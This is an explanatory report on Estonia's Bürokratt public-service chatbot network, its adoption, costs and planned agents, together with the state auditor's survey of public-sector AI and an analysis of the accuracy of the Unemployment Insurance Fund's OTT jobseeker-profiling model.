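# Estonia's Bürokratt virtual assistant and AI in its public services

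## What Bürokratt is and how it works

Bürokratt is the Estonian state's virtual assistant. In practice it is a set of chatbots that run on shared software and appear on public agencies' websites. A visitor types a question in everyday Estonian into a chat window and gets a written answer, around the clock if the agency chooses. When the chatbot cannot answer, a customer service representative takes over. RIA's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) describes the service in much the same way.

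The name Bürokratt plays on "bureaucrat" and *kratt*, a creature of Estonian folklore that does its master's work. Estonian officials call any practical application of AI a kratt. Two public bodies are responsible for Bürokratt. The Information System Authority, known by its Estonian initials RIA, develops the software and supports the agencies that install it. The digital ministry, which sets state policy on AI, was the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications until December 2024 and has been the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs since January 2025.

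RIA gave its most detailed account of Bürokratt in a questionnaire for the ministry's public list of algorithms, *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade* (2024) ("overview of algorithm use"). It classes Bürokratt as a channel for information and services, with no role in official decisions. It says the assistant should help people who do not know which agency to contact. A chatbot on one agency's website cannot do that unless it can reach the other agencies, and making that possible has taken longest.

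### From the vision paper to the first chat windows

*Democratic Legitimacy of algorithmic public services across Citizen–System Interfaces* (França, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, begins its account of Bürokratt in August 2018, when the ministry and the Government Office formed an expert group to propose ways of bringing AI into the public sector. The 2019 national AI strategy contained a first sketch of the assistant. The vision paper followed on 24 February 2020, according to the OECD's *Burokratt* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI policies. The team ran trials in 2020 and 2021.

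The *Report on Auditing Discrimination and Bias Within Estonian Public Sector ADM Systems* (2024), from Estonia's Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office, gives an earlier start date for the project, 2017. That is hard to reconcile with *The birth of Estonia's digital civil servant*, Computer Weekly's interview with Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer. Velsberg joined the ministry in 2018 and dates the concept to the strategy work that followed.

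The ministry announced Bürokratt in December 2021. *Estonia launches world’s first virtual AI-assistant for public services* (Horton, 2021) reported that people would speak to the assistant on their phones to file taxes, renew a passport or apply for family benefits, and later to apply for a bank loan. The assistant would draw on their data and remind them of deadlines. They would also be able to authorise payments, sign contracts and change entries in state registers by voice. Velsberg compared it to Siri and Alexa, and said that such assistants were now "a reality for the Estonian people".

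For the first release, in May 2022, Velsberg's team planned only personalised weather forecasts, because a mistake there would do little harm. In *Our Vision Of How The Government Should Function*, Flood described an assistant that would start with text and "eventually" add voice. Speech was one of the hardest parts because Estonian language technology lagged behind English. The government therefore set out to collect at least 4,000 hours of donated speech in a year and aimed for 95% recognition accuracy by 2025. According to the European Commission, Estonia also committed in its recovery plan to an assistant for both speech and text by the end of 2025.

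The first version went live in 2022, and from 2023 it spread across agency websites as a text chat. Interoperable Europe's *Government Virtual Assistant Bürokratt*, a page on an EU portal for shared public software, describes voice and sign language as part of the vision and the present product as a chat window. In the OECD entry, Estonian officials explain the pace by saying that a public assistant must set an example in security, data protection and reliability, that this may take longer than expected, and that Estonians expect a lot because their digital services are already good. This is a plausible reason for delays in handling passport renewals through the assistant, but a weaker one for why agencies' chatbots still could not pass a simple question to one another in 2025.

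From spring 2022, RIA developed Bürokratt entirely in public, from work plans to the daily delivery of code. In RIA's *Virtual assistant brings the benefits of technologies to every citizen* (2022), the project's architect, Rainer Türner, says this was because the agencies and the development partners, who were scattered around the world, needed to see the same information at the same time.

### Why a network and not one central chatbot

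Each Estonian agency has its own chatbot alongside its own databases, and a network is supposed to connect the chatbots. A single government chatbot with access to everything would be the simplest way to spare people from working out which agency to ask, but Estonian law makes this difficult. A long-standing principle says that people give a piece of data to only one government body, and data protection law keeps the data with that body. The Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office of Estonia concludes that ministries could not legally build a central data hub for mass queries.

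The argument is strongest for personal data, such as a tax balance or the status of an application. It is weaker for general questions about rules and procedures, which a central chatbot could answer from public web pages without accessing anyone's records. For these questions, the better reason is that each agency owns its chatbot, checks the material behind it and takes responsibility for its mistakes.

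An agency installs the software on infrastructure it controls, such as the State Cloud, the government's shared hosting service. It then chooses the texts its chatbot will use, and RIA has no central access to them. If a user needs personal information, staff can ask them to log in through TARA, the state authentication service. This happens in what RIA calls the "back room" of the chat, after the chatbot has left the conversation, so that no AI component handles the personal data.

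The first version of each of these was a trained-answer chatbot running on Rasa, a free, open-source framework. Staff list the topics for such a chatbot and write several example questions and one answer for each. The software learns from the examples to match new wording to a topic, then returns the stored answer word for word. A question about an expired identity card and a question about renewing one may therefore get the same answer. If no topic fits, a person has to answer.

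Having separate chatbots made this method harder. Rasa needs examples, but Estonia has only about 1.3 million people, and Velsberg told Computer Weekly that many agencies do not receive many requests. Experts interviewed by the equality auditors suggested training each chatbot on anonymized conversations from as many agencies as possible. They also reported that the chatbots misinterpreted some requests and had trouble with dialect and slang. Someone also had to rewrite answers by hand whenever a rule or fee changed.

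### One question, put to the wrong agency

Four pieces of software are meant to turn the separate chatbots into a network. The classifier selects which agency's chatbot should receive a question. The anonymiser removes personal details from the text. Distributed Message Rooms, a message-passing layer, carries encrypted conversations between agencies and keeps track of who may send what to whom. The fourth piece is a shared knowledge base, which appears on the 2025 roadmap summarised in Thian's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’*.

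Suppose someone on the Police and Border Guard Board's website asks when a tax refund will arrive, which is a question for the Tax and Customs Board. Both agencies use Bürokratt. The table shows the path the question would take through the planned network. The anonymiser's place in that path is inferred from its purpose.

| Step | What happens | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user types the question into the police chat window. | Live |
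| 2 | The police chatbot searches its own material and finds no answer. | Live |
| 3 | A member of the police staff takes over the chat. | Live |
| 4 | That person forwards the chat to the tax authority. | Planned as the first kind of transfer |
| 5 | Later, software replaces the manual transfer: the anonymiser strips out personal details and the classifier picks the tax authority. | Planned; RIA had a working anonymiser by September 2025 |
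| 6 | Distributed Message Rooms checks that the two agencies may exchange the message, and delivers it. | Prototype from 2022 |
| 7 | The tax chatbot answers in the window that the user already has open. | Planned |
| 8 | To learn about their own refund, the user logs in through TARA and a tax official looks it up. | Live within a single agency |

Official descriptions often don't distinguish the live steps from the planned ones. In a Microsoft (2023) customer story, Türner says that a question "will automatically be forwarded" to the right organisation, where the same request might earlier have taken two days. Yet RIA's later questionnaire lists both manual and automatic transfer among the next steps. In slides for a September 2025 talk, *Läbipaistvad ja privaatsed TI-assistendid riigisüsteemides*, the head of RIA's AI unit, Liutkevičius (2025), still described the network components as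 work in progress. The slides report good progress and the discovery of an anonymiser that works, but no launch.

The position in late 2026 is less clear. The OECD entry, updated on 24 November 2026, describes automatic direction to the right source in the present tense. RIA's summary from June mentions only information and the handover to a person. RIA builds the system, and a launch of the network would be the most important news about it in years, so the omission from RIA's summary is stronger evidence than the OECD's wording. The automatic steps are therefore best treated as planned.

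### From trained answers to retrieval

The individual chatbots changed while the network was still pending. Late in 2024 the equality auditors noted that Bürokratt could now use large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from huge amounts of text and can interpret questions and write answers. By September 2025 one agency was running the new version on its website, and more than ten others were testing it. The first site was id.ee, RIA's help site for electronic identity, according to a case study that Apolitical, a network for public servants, wrote with AI assistance.

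The new version uses retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An agency first chooses which documents and web pages to use as sources. When a user asks a question, the software searches those sources for relevant passages and gives them to the language model with the question. The model uses the passages to write an answer, which appears with a link to the source. For general questions, Bürokratt also draws on legal acts in the state gazette and articles from the state portal, eesti.ee. RIA does not name the model in its questionnaire, though it links to OpenAI's page on GPT-4 when it explains how such models are trained.

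Staff no longer have to think up many ways of asking about a lost PIN code, or store a reply for each topic. Instead, they gather the source documents, tidy them up and keep them current, because a model working from last year's fee table will give the wrong fee. Employees with trainer rights read through conversations, and when they find an error, they follow the link to the source and correct the text there. RIA, which develops Bürokratt and runs id.ee, reports that the assistant gives better answers on that site and needs less upkeep than the older chatbots, but Apolitical found few published measurements to check this against.

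RIA also wants to automate some of the upkeep. *Avaliku sektori andmete kogumine ja töötlemine suure keelemudeli tarbeks* (Vysotski and Volnikov, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, describes a program developed with the agency to collect the text of public websites. The program revisits each site on a set schedule, saves web pages, PDFs and Word files, removes news items and foreign-language text, and stores the rest in a structured form that keeps headings with their paragraphs. RIA's experts checked the collected data during the work. The two students could not test the data with the language model because Bürokratt's development had not yet reached that stage.

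A trained-answer chatbot can pick the wrong paragraph, but an official wrote that paragraph, and a user will often notice that it is about something else. A language model's errors can be harder to notice, because it can produce a fluent answer that fits the question but is false. Retrieval reduces this risk, but does not remove it, by giving the model a passage to answer from, provided that the search finds the right passage and the passage is up to date.

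RIA has given two accounts of how likely the chatbot is to give wrong information. According to Liutkevičius's slides, the new version avoids hallucinations, or statements invented by the language model, because it answers only from agencies' data. In the questionnaire, RIA rates the likelihood of wrong information as medium and the likely harm to people's rights as low, because the chatbot only informs and users can turn to a human or another official channel. The questionnaire is more believable, but its low rating for harm depends on users doubting an answer enough to check it, and they have less reason to doubt one that is well written and links to a source.

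In November 2026 the digital ministry reviewed the most popular AI applications and put Bürokratt on a yellow list, for use with caution, alongside ChatGPT and Claude, according to *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку* (2026), an article in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The ministry warned against any use of three other applications.

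### The open code

RIA publishes the code for both the assistant and Distributed Message Rooms on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. In November 2022, four months after the pilot with Microsoft ended, the account held 20 projects, including drafts and planned procurements as well as software in daily development. *Buerokratt*, a page in the Inter-American Development Bank's catalogue of reusable public software, lists the programming languages as TypeScript and Java and describes a modular system with separate tools for administrators, analysts, advisers and chatbot trainers. The code carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter or sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice.

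Private firms built much of Bürokratt. Microsoft's engineers and Net Group, an Estonian software company, worked with RIA on the message-passing prototype, and Net Group wrote the algorithm that helps people get relevant answers. Texta drew the original diagram of the retrieval system. França also lists Stacc and Solita as partners, and in its questionnaire RIA names Net Group, Fujitsu Estonia and Devtailor as the key developers.

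Estonia has offered Bürokratt to other countries from the beginning. Before the launch, Velsberg said that many governments had approached him, some of them from outside Europe. Biometric Update reported on a wider Estonian catalogue of 26 open-source building blocks for digital government, free for countries and companies to use. The development bank invites Latin American and Caribbean institutions to reuse Bürokratt and report their successes. None of these sources names a government outside Estonia that runs Bürokratt. That is not very surprising, since the code is written for Estonian login and hosting arrangements, and Velsberg now tells other governments that they can learn more from the principles, such as open interfaces and built-in consent, than from the specific technology.

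### Agents that file applications

RIA now plans to move from chatbots that answer questions to AI agents, which can work out a series of steps and use other systems to finish a task. Liutkevičius sets out four stages. The first is the present retrieval chatbot. The second is an assistant for a whole policy field, which would plan its own searches. In the third, an agency's assistant would carry out services that involve no sensitive data. In the fourth, each person would have a personal assistant that explains procedures, helps with forms and remembers deadlines, which is close to what the ministry announced in December 2021. Under the 2025 roadmap, work on personalised agents and a language model adapted to Estonian was to start in 2026. A later step was a link to Finland's AuroraAI, so that Estonians abroad could arrange local services through Bürokratt.

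RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a programme that runs from May 2026 to April 2028 on a budget of one million euros. It aims to let people authorise agents to apply for permits, submit documents and deal with state registers on their behalf. The main difficulty is that a public service must establish whom an agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do. The programme separates permission to read information, permission to perform an action, and permission to approve or sign. An agent allowed to fetch somebody's income data therefore needs separate permission to file a claim with it, and if the claim needs a signature, the person may still have to sign it. The person must also be able to withdraw a permission, and officials must be able to trace what the agent did and under whose authority.

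A related plan deals with the user's side of the same transaction. In June 2026 the government announced identity codes for AI agents (Estonian government, *Prime Minister Michal*, 2026). By October the draft had been narrowed to limit each person to one agent, and no ministry had approved it by the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Reason Reserve will test its permission checks on one selected service process, partly to find out where a human still has to step in.

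## Official figures on Bürokratt and other public-sector AI

According to the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025), ten public bodies were using Bürokratt, and no other Estonian-made AI tool was more widely used among the agencies surveyed. The office, which audits public spending and reports to parliament, completed the overview on 17 December 2024 and published it on 30 May 2025, so the count probably describes 2024.

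Two earlier counts exist. Velsberg, the chief data officer, spoke of six agencies in *Estonia's CDO on becoming AI-powered*, an undated interview in Government Transformation Magazine. Oja (2024) reproduced an official list of users from March 2024 in *Kasutajate kogemused avaliku sektori juturobotitega Politsei- ja Piirivalveameti Bürokrati näitel*, a University of Tartu master's thesis about people's experience with the police chatbot.

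| Date | Count | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, after the 2022 launch | 6 | Agencies | Government Transformation Magazine |
| March 2024 | 8 | Entries on a list of user bodies | Oja |
| December 2024, published May 2025 | 10 | Organisations | National Audit Office of Estonia |
| Early 2025 | 11 | Institutions | *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade* |
| October 2025 | 18 | Organisations | Velsberg, in Thian |
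| March 2026 | 22 | "Public-sector service environments" | OECD |

These counts use different units. Two of the eight entries from March 2024 belong to the Consumer Protection and Technical Surveillance Authority, which had one chatbot on its main website and another on the site of a business register. A "service environment" is presumably a website or portal like these, so the 22 environments may belong to fewer than 22 organisations. Adoption still clearly grew, with the fastest growth in 2025.

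The users include some of the agencies that Estonians deal with most, such as the Tax and Customs Board and the Police and Border Guard Board. Apolitical also names the Health Insurance Fund, Statistics Estonia, the Environment Agency and a local government, Rae Parish. Another municipality, Viimsi, had a chatbot that answered questions about kindergartens.

The state's AI action plan for 2024–2026 set a target of 100 public bodies using Bürokratt by the fourth quarter of 2026, as Oja reports. The plan expected this to result from connecting the agencies' chatbots to one another, which RIA has yet to announce. Even if every service environment were a separate institution, the March 2026 figure would be less than a quarter of the target. The action plan for 2025–2026 reportedly sets a target of only 18 institutions, from a baseline of 12, though neither number is confirmed. If both are right,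 the ministry cut the target by more than four-fifths, and Bürokratt had met the reduced target by October 2025.

The yellow rating that the digital ministry gave Bürokratt in November 2026 does not prevent agencies from joining. Silver Traat, who heads RIA's department for AI and innovation, said yellow does not mean a product is unsafe or banned, according to Äripäev's *Ministeerium* (2026).

### What it has cost

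In 2022 Velsberg told Computer Weekly that the platform had cost a little under €500,000 to create. He said that licensing commercial products for the twenty agencies interested in having a chatbot would have cost more than that in a single year. By the time of the audit overview, the state had spent more than €6 million on developing Bürokratt.

Velsberg's sum was for a base platform with user login, while the auditors' figure includes everything RIA and its contractors had developed since. Some of that work is useful outside the chat windows. For example, any public body or company can reuse RIA's anonymiser for free. Still, the comparison with commercial licences needs redoing. €6 million works out at €600,000 for each of the ten organisations then using Bürokratt. That average falls as more agencies join, because they share the same code, but rises with whatever RIA has spent since the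 overview.

Running costs look small by comparison. Apolitical puts hosting in the State Cloud at about €150 a month for each institution, plus charges for using a language model. If each of the 22 service environments paid that amount, hosting would cost just under €40,000 a year. The language-model charges depend on how many questions people ask, and Apolitical gives no figure for them. The €150 also excludes the time staff spend tidying source documents and checking conversations, which may well be an agency's largest expense.

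### The forecast of a million euros a year

Velsberg argued in Tech for Good's *Virtual assistants are the future of public services* that chatbots could save money. Nine agencies received about 630,000 e-mails a year, which cost an average of €4 each to answer, or about €2.5 million a year in total. If a chatbot handled 40% of the e-mails, or 252,000, the agencies would save about €1 million.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on several assumptions. People who now write e-mails must choose the chat window instead and get answers good enough that they don't write anyway. The chatbot must not attract many new questions that staff then have to take over. Velsberg also values every e-mail at the average cost, although a chatbot will mostly handle the simple ones, which are cheaper to answer. If those cost €2 each, the saving halves to about €500,000. An agency also saves money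 only if it then employs fewer people or gives them other useful work.

He gives no source for the 40%, but he cites earlier analyses which found that chatbots could be trained to answer 90% of clients' questions, so he may have considered the 40% cautious. The forecast excludes the cost of the chatbot. At €1 million a year, recovering the €6 million already spent would take more than six years, not counting running costs.

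In Computer Weekly, Velsberg instead attributed the same €1 million saving to automating 30% of e-mail forwarding and extending this to different services. The Police and Border Guard Board alone had to redirect more than 42,000 requests a year, or about 175 each working day. Even if forwarding a request cost €4, as much as answering one, the board would spend about €168,000 a year on forwarding, and automating 30% of it would save about €50,000. Saving €1 million would require many more agencies or much higher costs per request. It would also require automatic forwarding between agencies, which RIA still listed as a future step in 2025.

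The official accounts cite no published measurement that tests either forecast. RIA explains in *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade* that legal obstacles make it hard to measure savings jointly for all agencies, because each one keeps its own data. Each agency can, however, see statistics on its own chatbot's conversations and judge how far it reduces the workload. The legal explanation is convincing for the text of the conversations, which may contain personal details, but less so for totals. An agency could publish how many chats it had last year and how many its staff took over without revealing information about any individual.

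Four figures would do most to test the forecast:

- the number of conversations
- the share that end without help from staff
- the share of answers that are correct
- the change in e-mails and calls after an agency installs the chatbot

RIA's questionnaire, the audit overview and the OECD entry give none of these figures. According to the OECD entry, which Estonia's national contact point submitted, the Bürokratt team monitors how often people contact agencies and how many questions get correct answers. The entry reports "positive impacts" in most service environments, without numbers. RIA planned to start measuring customer satisfaction in 2025. Users can already leave a comment at the end of a chat and rate how likely they are to recommend the service.

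### Ten people try the police chatbot

The most detailed evidence on how Bürokratt works for its users comes from Oja, who knew of no earlier research on their experience. In 2023 the consultancy Civitta had studied which functions people wanted from the assistant, but not how well the existing one served them. In April 2024 Oja interviewed ten people over video calls, only one of whom had used Bürokratt before, and had them think aloud while using the chatbot on the Police and Border Guard Board's website.

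The chatbot was fairly easy to find. Eight of the ten participants looked in the bottom right corner of the page, where other websites put their chatbots. The other two used the site's search, and Oja had to direct one of them to the chat window. Participants liked the polite greeting, the fast replies and the offer to pass them to a person when the chatbot could not answer. It also handled some simple questions.

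Most participants nevertheless said the chatbot fell short of their expectations. It often misunderstood a question, or replied with a link and left them to look for the answer themselves. One participant worded the same question four ways without getting the right answer. Another typed a whole paragraph and waited about four minutes, thinking the chatbot might be searching for a detailed reply, but none came. A third compared searching for the right keyword to playing bingo. Several wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant, as a person would. The chat window did not fit on a phone screen.

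Oja interviewed ten people who had used the chatbot on one website, too few to establish how often it fails. They were also using the older trained-answer version, and much of what annoyed them follows from its design. A language model should cope better with long or unusually worded questions, but the interviews took place too early to show whether its answers are also correct more often.

A larger study would be feasible because Estonian agencies have conversation records. Oja cites research by Følstad and Bjerkreim-Hanssen, who analysed 2,663 conversations with chatbots serving six Norwegian municipalities and found that 77% contained only one user request.

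### What people can do with it now

The live service still answers typed questions and hands people over to staff. RIA's current description includes none of the spoken requests, applications, payments or reminders announced in 2021.

Some of the smaller plans are also hard to find in the present service. Velsberg told Computer Weekly in 2022 that the first languages would be Estonian, Russian and English, and that Latvian might follow for fishermen seeking permits. RIA's current summary mentions only everyday Estonian. Velsberg also wanted most major agencies to be part of Bürokratt by 2025, with the government working as a single, round-the-clock channel. Several major agencies have joined, but each still runs a separate channel.

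### The state auditor's survey

Bürokratt is one of fairly few AI systems that Estonian agencies use regularly. The National Audit Office of Estonia sent questionnaires to 58 public bodies and received 48 replies. Twenty of these bodies had created their own AI solutions, and together they had fewer than 30 in active use. The digital ministry's public list, by contrast, contained more than 130 solutions from 53 organisations.

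Much of the gap is due to the ministry's list, which had not been updated for two or three years when the auditors examined it and included one-off projects and systems that agencies had since abandoned. Several specialists told the auditors that some entries were not AI, though this depends on the definition. The auditors regard the ability to learn as essential and class a system with fixed inputs and outputs as ordinary automation. Under the looser definition in the EU's AI Act, which they also quote, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so it need not keep learning once it is in use.

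The survey also covered less than the ministry's list. Health is the largest category on the list, with 27 entries, but no hospital or university was among the survey's 48 respondents. The survey therefore does not show that more than 100 of the listed systems are out of use. The auditors' account of the rest is a little confusing, since they also state that most solutions are still in testing and bring no significant savings, better services or faster decisions.

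The agencies were more positive. Of the 20 with their own solutions, 95% said that a benefit was less work for staff, 85% better use of data, 80% better decisions and 75% faster services. Fewer named happier customers (55%) or lower costs (45%). These percentages are the opinions of the organisations that commissioned the systems, and with only 20 agencies, each answer counts for five percentage points. Even so, Velsberg's forecast depends on less work for staff leading to savings, and while nearly all the agencies believed that AI had reduced their staff's work, fewer than half believed that it had saved money.

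Eighteen of these agencies collected user feedback and 17 had a person check the results, but only six used independent testing and four carried out regular audits.

### Why there are not more

Poor data was the most common obstacle, named by 80% of the 20 agencies, followed by funding (65%) and a lack of technical knowledge (60%). Agencies also named access to data and the law (50% each), security risks and technological limits (45% each), and difficulties in cooperation and weak IT infrastructure (40% each).

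Data problems extend well beyond the agencies that build AI. Of all 48 respondents, 38 rated the quality of their databases as only satisfactory or poor, and a third were doing nothing to assess or improve it. The auditors cite health records, where doctors enter much of the information as free text. A program cannot easily compare thousands of these notes unless everyone uses the same terms and formats.

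The National Audit Office of Estonia found that agencies' main legal difficulty was data protection. An agency needs a legal basis for using personal data, both to train a model and to run it. Some agencies dropped their projects because they did not know the rules well. The auditors want the digital ministry to provide more guidance and training.

Funding is mostly a problem after a system has been built. The state planned to spend €60 million on AI in 2024–2026, of which €12 million was for creating AI solutions and the rest for supporting work such as research, training and language technology. EU grants pay for much of the development but usually cannot pay for maintenance, so an agency may get a system almost free and then have to maintain it from its ordinary budget. The auditors connect this with the number of abandoned projects on the ministry's list.

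Thirty-seven of the 48 bodies also had no strategy or action plan for AI, and the ministry had never reported on how it carried out its own national strategies. Thirty-five organisations had used ChatGPT, more than three times as many as had used Bürokratt. The two mostly serve different purposes, since Bürokratt answers the public and ChatGPT helps officials with their own work. Of the 41 organisations using foreign AI tools, 33 had no internal rules for using them safely.

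### Tax refunds, mown fields and parliamentary speeches

Most of the systems the auditors describe recognise patterns in images, speech or records, and the public never sees them. The Tax and Customs Board uses a data-mining model to help find fraudulent claims for value added tax refunds. A business that pays more of this tax on its purchases than it collects on its sales can claim back the difference, so a false purchase invoice can bring it a refund it is not owed. The board uses a second model, alongside its older rule-based checks, to look for labour-tax fraud. It also uses AI to classify customs X-ray images and detect contraband.

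The Agricultural Registers and Information Board, which pays farm subsidies, uses satellite data to detect whether fields have been mown. This lets it monitor far more land than inspectors could visit. The Unemployment Insurance Fund's OTT, which predicts whether a jobseeker will find work, is unusual among the examples because it assesses individual people.

The Environment Agency uses AI to identify the species of animals photographed by trail cameras. A conventional statistical method, the random encounter model, then estimates how many animals live in the area from how often they pass the cameras, how fast they move and how much ground each camera covers. Errors in identifying the species therefore carry through into the population estimate.

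A system called HANS transcribes speech in parliament. Estonian Public Broadcasting uses similar technology for live subtitles and for transcripts of archived programmes. Mistakes in this text are comparatively easy to catch, because anyone can compare it with the recording. The tax models are harder to judge from outside. The National Audit Office of Estonia gives no accuracy figures for any of these systems, so readers of its overview cannot tell how many false refund claims the tax models catch or how many honest businesses they flag by mistake.

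## The Unemployment Insurance Fund's OTT tool

OTT estimates how likely an unemployed person is to find work, and how likely they are to lose it again. The name is short for *otsustustugi*, Estonian for "decision support", and is also a common boy's name. Unlike the tax authority's fraud models, OTT comes with published accuracy figures, and researchers have interviewed some of its users.

The Unemployment Insurance Fund developed the tool because its counsellors have little time for each client. According to Leinuste's *Decision support tool „OTT“ for employment counsellors in the Estonian PES* (2021), a job mediation counsellor had 220 to 320 clients and about 20 minutes for each, while a case manager had 140 to 180 clients and about 30 minutes for each. *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski et al., 2024) reports that counsellors typically meet six to eight clients a day. At eight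 a day, a counsellor with 320 clients would need 40 working days to see everyone once, so some clients have to wait. If the wrong clients wait, the counsellor spends time on people who would have found a job anyway and notices too late that others need help.

Before OTT, counsellors relied on experience, rules of thumb and about 45 indicators that they went through by hand, according to the OECD's *OTT2* (2026).

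### From records to a forecast

OTT's model uses about 60 attributes, which describe both the person (such as education, past jobs and the right to benefits) and the labour market (such as the number and type of vacancies in each region). The Fund gets some of the data from other agencies' registers, including wages from the tax authority. Jobseekers supply more when they register, such as where they live, which languages they speak, whether they have caring duties and whether they have been released from prison.

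The sources differ on whether the model includes health data. Nortal's *OTT*, an account of the first year by the software company that helped build the tool, lists health restrictions among the model's attributes. Õiguskantsler's *Prognoosimudeli OTT kasutamine Eesti Töötukassa töös* (2025), a letter from Estonia's Chancellor of Justice to the Fund, states that the model contains no health data. The letter is the better guide to recent practice because it is newer and the Chancellor's advisers had questioned the developers.

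The model is a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a chain of questions, such as whether their last job lasted more than a year and whether they are over 50, until it reaches a group of past jobseekers with similar answers. A single tree easily picks up chance patterns in the data, so the software builds hundreds of trees and combines their results. Each tree uses a different random sample of past records and considers only a few randomly chosen attributes at each branch. In the simplest version, if 36 out of 100 trees predict that somebody will find work, the forecast is a 36% chance of finding work.

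The developers trained OTT on five years of unemployment records. On the 35th day after a person registers, OTT estimates their probabilities of finding work and of becoming unemployed again, and lists the ten factors that most affect their prospects. The OECD says this assessment takes place at registration, but the Chancellor's letter and Nortal both give day 35.

Descriptions also differ on whether the job forecast covers six months or a year, and neither the Fund's slides nor the OECD entry gives a period. Six months is more likely, because Weitz and colleagues give 180 days, and counsellors at their workshop referred to finding a job "within six months" when they drafted explanations for the forecasts. The one-year figure probably comes from the second probability, which Nortal describes as the chance of becoming unemployed again within a year.

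### What the counsellor sees

In Leinuste's example, a client has a 36% probability of moving into employment, which OTT labels "very low", and an 18% probability of returning to unemployment. OTT shows the main factors with these figures. Counsellors see the forecast in the same program where they keep notes and write each client's action plan, and a dashboard shows the risk levels across their caseload. Jobseekers do not see their forecasts.

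The counsellor can use the forecast to decide how often to contact a client and whether to do so online, by phone or in person. The factors may indicate a need for a computer course or a new assessment of the person's capacity for work. Managers can see which counsellors have the most difficult clients and share out the work. Counsellors must send in feedback on the forecast by the 65th day of registration, which gives them about a month.

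A factor listed by OTT can help to predict unemployment without causing it. Suppose OTT lists the lack of a driving licence for a client in a rural area. People without licences may also have less money or less work experience, so paying for driving lessons could help less than the forecast implies. Counsellors at the workshop wanted to use OTT to find out how a client could improve the prediction, but a model that has learned only which people found work in the past cannot reliably show which changes would help.

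OTT leaves the decision to the counsellor, but the Fund automates many decisions on unemployment benefits with a separate system that applies fixed rules to data from state registers. Finestmedia, which developed the system, reports an average of 1,350 automatic benefit decisions a month. Together with automatic decisions to end benefits, these make up nearly half of the Fund's decisions on unemployment benefits and allowances.

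### From five offices to OTT2

Work on OTT began in 2018. The Fund studied what other countries had done and built the model with Nortal and the University of Tartu's Centre for IT Impact Studies. Five regional offices tried it from February to September 2020, and all counsellors could use it from October. By then the pandemic had greatly increased the need for it. About 96,000 people registered as unemployed that year, and the Fund had 350 counsellors.

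The Fund paid for most of the work from its own budget, according to an interviewee in Nõmmik's *Applicability of AI-enabled Solutions in Public Employment Services* (2023). OTT therefore avoided the maintenance problem that the state auditors found in grant-funded systems.

The main change in OTT2 is that it updates a jobseeker's assessment when, for example, the person finishes a training course or misses an assigned activity. The first version assessed each jobseeker only once. OTT2 also shows how the main factors in the forecast change over time. The Fund retrains the model periodically on new data, and the model does not change by itself between these updates.

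The Fund also planned a pilot from April 2026 in which OTT2 would affect people more directly. The lowest-risk jobseekers, about 20% of those newly registered, would no longer have to attend counselling, and counsellors would spend the time on others. Leinuste said in 2021 that nothing would be decided on the model's output alone, but the OECD does not explain whether a counsellor must confirm that each person belongs in the low-risk group. If no one does, the forecast in effect determines who gets less attention.

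### How accurate are the forecasts?

*Profiling of Registered Unemployed* (Allan, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, is the most detailed public test of this kind of forecast and predates OTT's launch. It used the Fund's records of 256,703 periods of unemployment from 2014–2017. About 10% lasted at least 360 days, the thesis's threshold for long-term unemployment. Allan trained three models on 80% of the records and tested them on the remaining 51,341. One was a random forest. Another, logistic regression, adds up a weighted score from the attributes. The third, gradient boosting, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

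The table gives the results when each model flags anyone with an estimated risk above 30%. The last row, calculated from the same test cases, gives the results of flagging nobody.

| Method | All forecasts that were correct | Long-term unemployed people it flagged | Flagged people who became long-term unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88% | 24% | 40% |
| Random forest | 87% | 33% | 37% |
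| Gradient boosting | 88% | 28% | 42% |
| Flag nobody | 89% | 0% | – |

By overall accuracy, flagging nobody beats all three models, because almost nine in ten people find work or leave the register within the year. It would be useless to a counsellor. The random forest was the least accurate of the four but found the most people at risk, 1,823 out of 5,463. It missed the other 3,640 and wrongly flagged 3,098 people. When Allan raised the threshold to 60%, the random forest's accuracy rose to 90%, while the share of long-term unemployed people it found fell to under 5%. (Anyone who consults the thesis should know that it calls this share "specificity", because it treats people who avoid long-term unemployment as the positive cases.)

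The models do better on a measure that does not depend on the threshold. If one person who became long-term unemployed and one who did not are picked at random, the random forest assigns the first a higher risk about 77% of the time, compared with 78% for gradient boosting, 75% for logistic regression and 50% for guessing. The models are good enough to help rank a long list of clients, but they still put many people in the wrong place.

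These error rates give an idea of how hard it is to predict unemployment from the Fund's records, but they are not OTT's own. Allan predicted a year of unemployment, whereas OTT predicts a job within about six months and has labour-market information that the thesis lacked.

Nortal's *Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund prevents unemployment with Artificial Intelligence* advertises "95% forecast accuracy" for OTT, and the OECD repeats the figure as "over 95%", but neither defines it. The number could be the share of all forecasts that were right, the share that were right among people whom OTT rated as low-risk, or something else. In an invented example that shows why the definition matters, 6 of 100 jobseekers become long-term unemployed.

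| Invented figures | OTT-like tool flags them | Tool does not flag them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become long-term unemployed | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Do not | 1 | 93 | 94 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

OTT classifies 95 out of 100 people correctly, but it misses four of the six who most need help. It would classify 94 people correctly if it flagged nobody.

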